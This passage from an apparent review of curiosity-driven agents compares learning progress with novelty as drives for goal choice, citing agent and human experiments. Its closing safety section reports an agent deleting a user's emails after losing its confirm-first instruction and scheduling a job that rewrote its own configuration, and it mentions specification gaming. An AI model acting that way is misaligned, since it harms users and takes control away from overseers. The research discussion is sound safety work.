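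An earlier experiment in a simpler two-dimensional world suggests that agents guided by learning progress also need to seek novelty. One agent chose goals uniformly from everything it had seen. GRIMGEP directed it to the room with a movable object, where there was most to learn, but this improved its performance only a little. Agents that also chose novel goals within that room did much better.

The experiments have several limits as a test of one signal against the other:

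- In the three-room environment, every agent with GRIMGEP used novelty as well, so the results show what progress adds to novelty and not which of the two works better alone.
- GRIMGEP used its choice of clusters to select training data for the map and replacement goals for hindsight relabelling, as well as goals to attempt. Some of the gain may come from the data the networks learned from, an ambiguity that CURIOUS shares.
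- The object detector had learned from labelled photographs, which limits the method to environments with realistic objects.
- The score ignored the distance and angle from which the agent saw an object, and an object counted as visible even if only a pixel or two of it was in view.

Both worlds also contained a television as a distractor, so Kovač and colleagues did not measure whether adding progress makes an agent do worse when there are no distractors. In MountainCar without distractors, agents using several of the novelty bonuses explored more than agents using LPM did.

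## Do self-set goals last longer than novelty-seeking?

In the agent experiments described so far, researchers recorded success rates, coverage and choices of goal, but did not directly measure how long an agent would keep pursuing a goal it was free to drop. A comparison with novelty-seeking therefore has to rely on how the algorithms work and on results collected for other purposes.

| What directs the agent | Within an attempt | Across practice | The drive late in training |
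|---|---|---|---|
| Goals chosen by ALP (CURIOUS) | Holds one goal for the episode | Leaves mastered and stalled goals, returns when competence changes | Fades when measurable progress ends |
| Goals chosen by novelty (Skew-Fit) | Holds one goal for the episode | Favours rare outcomes, whether or not practice improves them | Settles into an even spread over outcomes |
| Goals of intermediate difficulty (Goal GAN) | Holds one goal for the episode | Keeps a goal while its success rate is within the limits, even on a plateau | Ends when no goal is within the limits |
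| Bonus for novel states (RND) | Has no goal to hold | Has no goal to return to | Fades as states become familiar |
| Skills drawn at random (DIAYN) | Holds one skill for the episode | Gives every skill an equal share | Reward stays at its ceiling |

Persistence within an attempt, shown in the first column, depends on whether an agent has goals, not on whether it chooses them by learning progress or by novelty. CURIOUS keeps its goal throughout an episode because the program fixes it, and Skew-Fit, which chooses goals for their novelty, keeps them just as firmly. The exceptions also come from rules that engineers wrote, such as the distance limit that made the 2013 robot arm give up on a goal, or the rule that let an agent in Craftax switch briefly to another goal before resuming the first.

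### A mastered goal, a slow one and a random one

Across practice, the signal matters a great deal. Suppose an agent's competence after *n* attempts at a goal is $C(n) = 1 - e^{-n/20}$, so that it improves quickly at first and then levels off near 1. Its progress over the last ten attempts is

$$C(n) - C(n-10) = e^{-n/20}\,(e^{1/2} - 1) \approx 0.65\,e^{-n/20}$$

The table compares this with a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, treating each attempt as one visit.

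| Attempts | Competence | Progress over the last 10 attempts | Count bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

Between the 10th and the 100th attempt at a goal, learning progress falls by a factor of 90, while the count-based novelty bonus falls by a factor of about three, so the bonus lasts much longer on a mastered goal. If an agent divides its practice between a mastered goal with 100 attempts and a similar goal with 20, the mastered goal gets about 2% of the practice when the agent weights goals by progress and 31% when it weights them by the bonus.

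An agent that chooses its own goals compares each goal's progress with that of the others, so a goal with progress of 0.004 would still attract most of the practice if every other goal were at 0.0001. For an agent that adds a novelty bonus to its reward, however, a small bonus has little effect when the outside reward is large.

The result also depends on how long the goal takes to learn. If the 20 in the formula becomes 200, learning progress falls by only 36% between the 10th and the 100th attempt, while the count bonus still falls by 68%. The two fall by the same percentage over this range when the constant is about 78, which gives a competence of 0.72 after 100 attempts. Learning progress can thus outlast novelty on a goal that the agent is still far from mastering. The count bonus declines at the same rate whether or not the agent is learning.

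A goal that is hard to start on causes the opposite problem. If the agent fails its first 50 attempts, its measured progress stays at zero, and it returns to the goal only when goals are drawn uniformly at random. MAGELLAN's agent lost its progress signal this way when it had mastered growing plants but had not yet grown an animal. A bonus based on attempts would still be 0.14 after those 50 failures, which would keep the agent trying, but it would do the same for an impossible goal. A bonus based on outcomes might not help. Skew-Fit, for example, builds its goals from states the robot has recorded, so an outcome the robot has never produced gets no extra weight.

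On a goal that depends on chance, true progress is always zero. A count bonus fades on such a goal if the same few outcomes keep recurring, but a bonus for prediction error does not, as with the noisy television. The prediction-error bonus is therefore one of the most persistent drives an agent could have, even though the agent learns nothing from pursuing this kind of goal.

The case that absolute learning progress (ALP) lasts longer than novelty-seeking is strongest when an agent loses a skill, as in CURIOUS's faster recovery after the sensor shift. Visit counts only grow, so a count-based bonus cannot rise again when competence falls. A prediction-error bonus can rise again, but only if the agent's predictions also get worse.

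With four modules, random choice gives each one 25% of the practice throughout training, whereas CURIOUS may cut a mastered module to 10%. Random choice is therefore more persistent if persistence just means continuing to practise. Absolute learning progress (ALP) gives better timing, because it reduces practice on a skill that is stable and restores it when the skill gets worse.

The drive to make progress can last beyond any particular goal, but only while the agent has other goals on which it can still improve. Engineers can provide more of these through the way they describe goals, as with the humanoid robot's hand paths, and a system that writes its own tasks can add still more. Novelty also runs out in a small, predictable world, while DIAYN's reward continues but stops leading the agent to anything new.

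### People choosing what to practise

People can leave an activity whenever they like, so experiments on human curiosity come closer to measuring persistence. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 adults played a game with three cartoon characters that hid behind a hedge. Players clicked where they expected a character to reappear, then saw where it was. The characters differed in how widely their hiding places were scattered and how often the pattern moved. Players could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for good guesses. The game ended when one character had hidden 35 times.

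The researchers used a model of learning to estimate each player's progress, the fall in prediction error from one trial to the next. Progress predicted whether players stayed with a character or left (*p* = 0.005). Novelty, which fell as a player saw more of a character, did not significantly predict this (*p* = 0.09). Both helped predict which character the player picked next. These results suggest that people stay for progress and use novelty mainly to choose where to go next. They are far from conclusive, because 55 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of novelty on staying, and the game was short, averaging 74 trials.

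Poli and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Adults chose freely among 64 games and reported how much they were improving, but their reports were unrelated to what they chose next. They moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games to familiar ones. Poli and colleagues suggest that self-reports measure progress poorly.

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) included an activity that nobody could learn. They analysed data from 382 people, who guessed which of two foods a monster liked and immediately saw whether they were right. In the easiest of four monster families, one visible feature varied and determined the food. In the second, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the third, the answer depended on both. The fourth family's preferences were random. After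 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants freely chose which family to play with on each of 250 further trials. Everyone received one dollar regardless of how well they did.

The experimenters told 196 of the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 received no goal. The table shows how each group divided its free trials.

| Family | Told to learn | No goal given |
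|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People told to learn spent the most time on the unlearnable family. They still did better overall than people without a goal, with 88 (45%) mastering all three learnable families compared with 52 (28%). The external goal made people more tolerant of errors, which helped them with hard activities but led them to waste effort on the impossible one.

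To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the value of each activity as

$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP$$

where *PC* is the number of correct guesses in the last 15 trials of that activity and *LP* is the difference between the earlier and later parts of the same window. The two weights varied from person to person. A model with both terms explained the choices better than either term alone for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others. The average weight on *LP* was about the same in both groups, so nobody had to ask people to follow their progress.

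The researchers then compared people whose choices mostly followed progress with people who mostly sought out low scores. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. From about the 80th trial, those who sought low scores increasingly chose the random family, where low scores were always available. Ten and colleagues did not assign people to these strategies, and they estimated the weights from the same session in which they measured mastery. The comparison therefore cannot show that following progress caused the better results.

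Four-year-olds seem to use both signals too. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children played a similar hiding game on a touchscreen. They chose characters that were more novel and offered more progress, and the children who were more interested in progress tended to learn better.

### Where people differ from the algorithms

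People and CURIOUS may respond differently to getting worse. *Preschoolers Are Sensitive to Their Performance Over Time* reports four experiments with 274 children aged four to six. Children in conditions where they improved were more likely to take on challenges, and to teach others, than children whose performance fell or stayed level. This fits plain learning progress, which is negative when performance falls, better than ALP, under which a fall is also a reason to practise. The comparison is loose because taking on a new challenge is different from returning to a skill one is losing. Failure may also discourage a child, and ALP has no equivalent of that.

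People can also persist when their results have not changed at all. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of someone trying to open a combination lock. Every attempt fails until the last, so ordinary learning progress is zero, yet each failure rules out a combination. They call this hidden improvement latent learning progress (LLP) and measure what remains to be done:

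$$LLP = 1 - \frac{\text{sequences tried}}{\text{possible sequences}}$$

After a person has tried 12 of 24 possible sequences, all of them failures, LLP is 0.5, but the chance that the next untried sequence works has doubled from 1/24 to 1/12. LLP drops to zero once the person finds the answer.

Molinaro and colleagues tested this in an online game in which 175 adults played alchemists. On each of 144 trials, players chose one of six potions and tried a sequence of ingredients, and the flask either filled or stayed empty. Each potion needed either two ingredients in the right order (12 possible sequences) or four (24). Some recipes combined others, so a player who noticed this had far fewer sequences to try. LLP explained players' choices of potion better than ordinary learning progress did, though strategies differed between people.

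The measure works well here because the possibilities are few and a failed recipe never works later. A robot learning to grasp has no short list of movements to eliminate, and a movement that fails today may succeed after a small adjustment. Molinaro and colleagues knew of no artificial agent that chose goals by LLP. Such an agent could keep pursuing a hard goal before its first success if it modelled well enough what its failures had ruled out.

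Another difference is that people tend to repeat their earlier choices. Molinaro and colleagues predicted choices better when they allowed for this tendency, and Ten and colleagues mention a similar pattern. CURIOUS's formula doesn't include it. If a module's ALP falls to zero, the module loses its extra share of practice, however long the agent has spent on it. Some human persistence may therefore come from habit or the effort of switching rather than from progress or novelty.

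Each of these experiments took a single session, but a pianist's interest in a sonata may last for years. Ten and colleagues cite a four-stage account by Hidi and Renninger, in which a person's surroundings first trigger an interest and the person later sustains it by generating new questions. That could explain how a drive based on progress lasts for decades, since each answer gives the person something else to learn. Nobody has yet tested whether a person's choices over 250 trials are related to their interests over a lifetime.

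### What remains after training

When training ends, engineers usually keep the goal-conditioned policy and turn off the goal chooser. The policy retains the agent's skills but has no goal until someone supplies one. For example, a robot arm trained on many box positions has no lasting preference for any of them.

An agent that was trained on a single task and never chose a goal can end up with a more fixed direction than one that spent its training choosing its own goals. For example, an arm that has only ever earned reward for pushing a box left will push left whenever it runs, without any instruction.

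Engineers could leave the goal chooser running after training stops, but if the policy no longer learns, its competence stops changing in a stable environment, and ALP soon measures only random variation in its results. If they also freeze the ALP estimates, the agent will keep favouring whatever it was improving at when training stopped. A novelty-based chooser can still work with a frozen policy because it can keep tracking which outcomes are rare.

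Some traces of training may remain in the policy itself. For example, Cathomen and colleagues' robots stuck to the first skill of an episode, but that was probably a side effect of training rather than a preference.

### Preferences that designers want to last

A designer may want a robot to keep caring for plants after it has learned how. Multiplying learning progress by each goal's importance does not achieve this, because progress on a mastered goal is zero and so the product is zero too. The designer could reserve a share of practice for important goals, as the Craftax experiments did for their targets, or schedule reviews, as ReMind did for language models. These measures preserve the skill, but the robot also needs a goal that applies outside practice if it is to use the skill there.

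In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues propose placing such lasting aims above the goals a robot sets for itself. They worry that robots with intrinsic motivation become absorbed in anything interesting and learn little that their users need. Such a robot might also search a personal bag or break fragile things. In their framework, a purpose is what a designer or user wants, and a desire is the robot's internal version of it. Engineers can build in a desire, such as keeping the battery charged, or the robot can learn one from a user, such as sorting fruit into containers.

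A robot's goals change with its surroundings, but the desire they serve stays the same. Sorting fruit might mean putting bananas in a basket in one kitchen and apples in a pot in another. The robot could master and drop each of these goals while the desire continued to direct what it learned next. Baldassarre and colleagues count a desire as aligned with a purpose if both correspond to the same state of the world in every setting.

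This provides for persistence more explicitly than any of the progress-based methods does, but it leaves the hard problems unsolved. The robot has to form the right desire from what a user shows it, because it would persist in a wrong one too. It also has to find goals that satisfy the desire in an unfamiliar place and decide between conflicting desires.

### Safety and goals that change

AI safety researchers often start with the problem of an agent that pursues its objective too persistently. In a standard thought experiment, a very capable machine pursues the trivial aim of making paperclips at any cost. An agent that follows learning progress would stop practising paperclips once it could make them reliably. But if its goal space held a separate goal for each larger quantity, it could keep making progress by producing more, just as OMNI's hypothetical agent could by rearranging silverware.

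Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, are concerned with systems that keep inventing, including those inspired by evolution. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm optimises.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue.

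Their main example is biological evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction yet produced people who use birth control and care about justice. The designer of an open-ended system has similarly indirect influence, more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

Ecoffet and colleagues see the gap between incentives as both a danger and an opportunity. They argue that much of what people value exists because humans moved beyond evolution's incentive, so it may be desirable for artificial agents to do the same. But agents that can depart from their designers' incentives could also depart from human interests. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that safety may depend on whether these agents share human values or respect people's moral worth. They add that agents might be more likely to reason their way to the same moral judgements if objective moral truths exist, which philosophers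 dispute. A progress-based rule doesn't help with safety, because it favours a harmful skill as much as a useful one if competence at both changes equally fast.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, focus on the opposite problem from the paperclip machine, which is that objectives may drift. They define an open-ended system by its output, which must stay novel to an observer while remaining possible to learn from. The observer estimates the harm that each future output might do. A safety check fails to last if, for some times $t < t' < t^*$,

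$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon$$

Here $R_t(A)$ is the harm an observer expects from output *A* given what they know at time *t*, and ε is the acceptable limit. An output at time *t′* can be within the limit while a later one exceeds it, so Sheth and colleagues want testing to continue as long as the system changes.

The formula describes a possible failure but does not show how often it happens. Among the agents covered here, the argument applies least to those like CURIOUS, whose goals and scoring rules came from engineers. It applies more strongly to systems in which a language model writes both the tasks and the tests for success, because nobody can inspect those goals in advance.

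The 2026 version of the paper cites two reported incidents with OpenClaw, a language-model agent that can act on a user's computer. In one, the agent had been instructed to confirm before acting, but it lost that instruction when the program compressed its memory, and it began deleting the user's emails. In the other, it scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. Neither agent was choosing goals by novelty or progress, but the email case shows that a task can outlast the limits placed on it. A designer who wants an agent's preferences to last has to make its restrictions last too.

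Sheth and colleagues answer three opposing views:

- Groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. They reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not survive in a longer or less restricted one, and that groups can also amplify failures.
- Open-ended methods can make other systems safer by finding their weaknesses. They accept this benefit but argue that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict.
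- Safety measures may be unenforceable, or so strict that they prevent valuable work. They reply that they do not want broad limits on development, and that early analysis could prevent harsher rules later.

The last reply is milder than the paper's opening position, which is that the risks should be dealt with before further development. The two could be consistent if only deployment in high-stakes settings had to wait, and Sheth and colleagues accept freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety cannot all be maximised together. Their examples make this plausible but do not prove that improving two of them always reduces the third.

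*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is more in favour of building such systems but recognises some of the same dangers. It warns of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies its scoring rule without doing what its designer intended. Both risks are greater when a system acts immediately on what it invents. The paper suggests borrowing from research on safe exploration and on penalties for large side effects. For an agent that sets its own goals, this could mean ruling out some goals no matter how much progress they offer.

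Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations because they think there is too little evidence. One experiment they propose would be easy to run on agents like CURIOUS. Researchers would train a system for a while, copy it, and continue training each copy with different random choices. If the copies went on to practise very different things, a designer would have little basis for predicting which goals would last.
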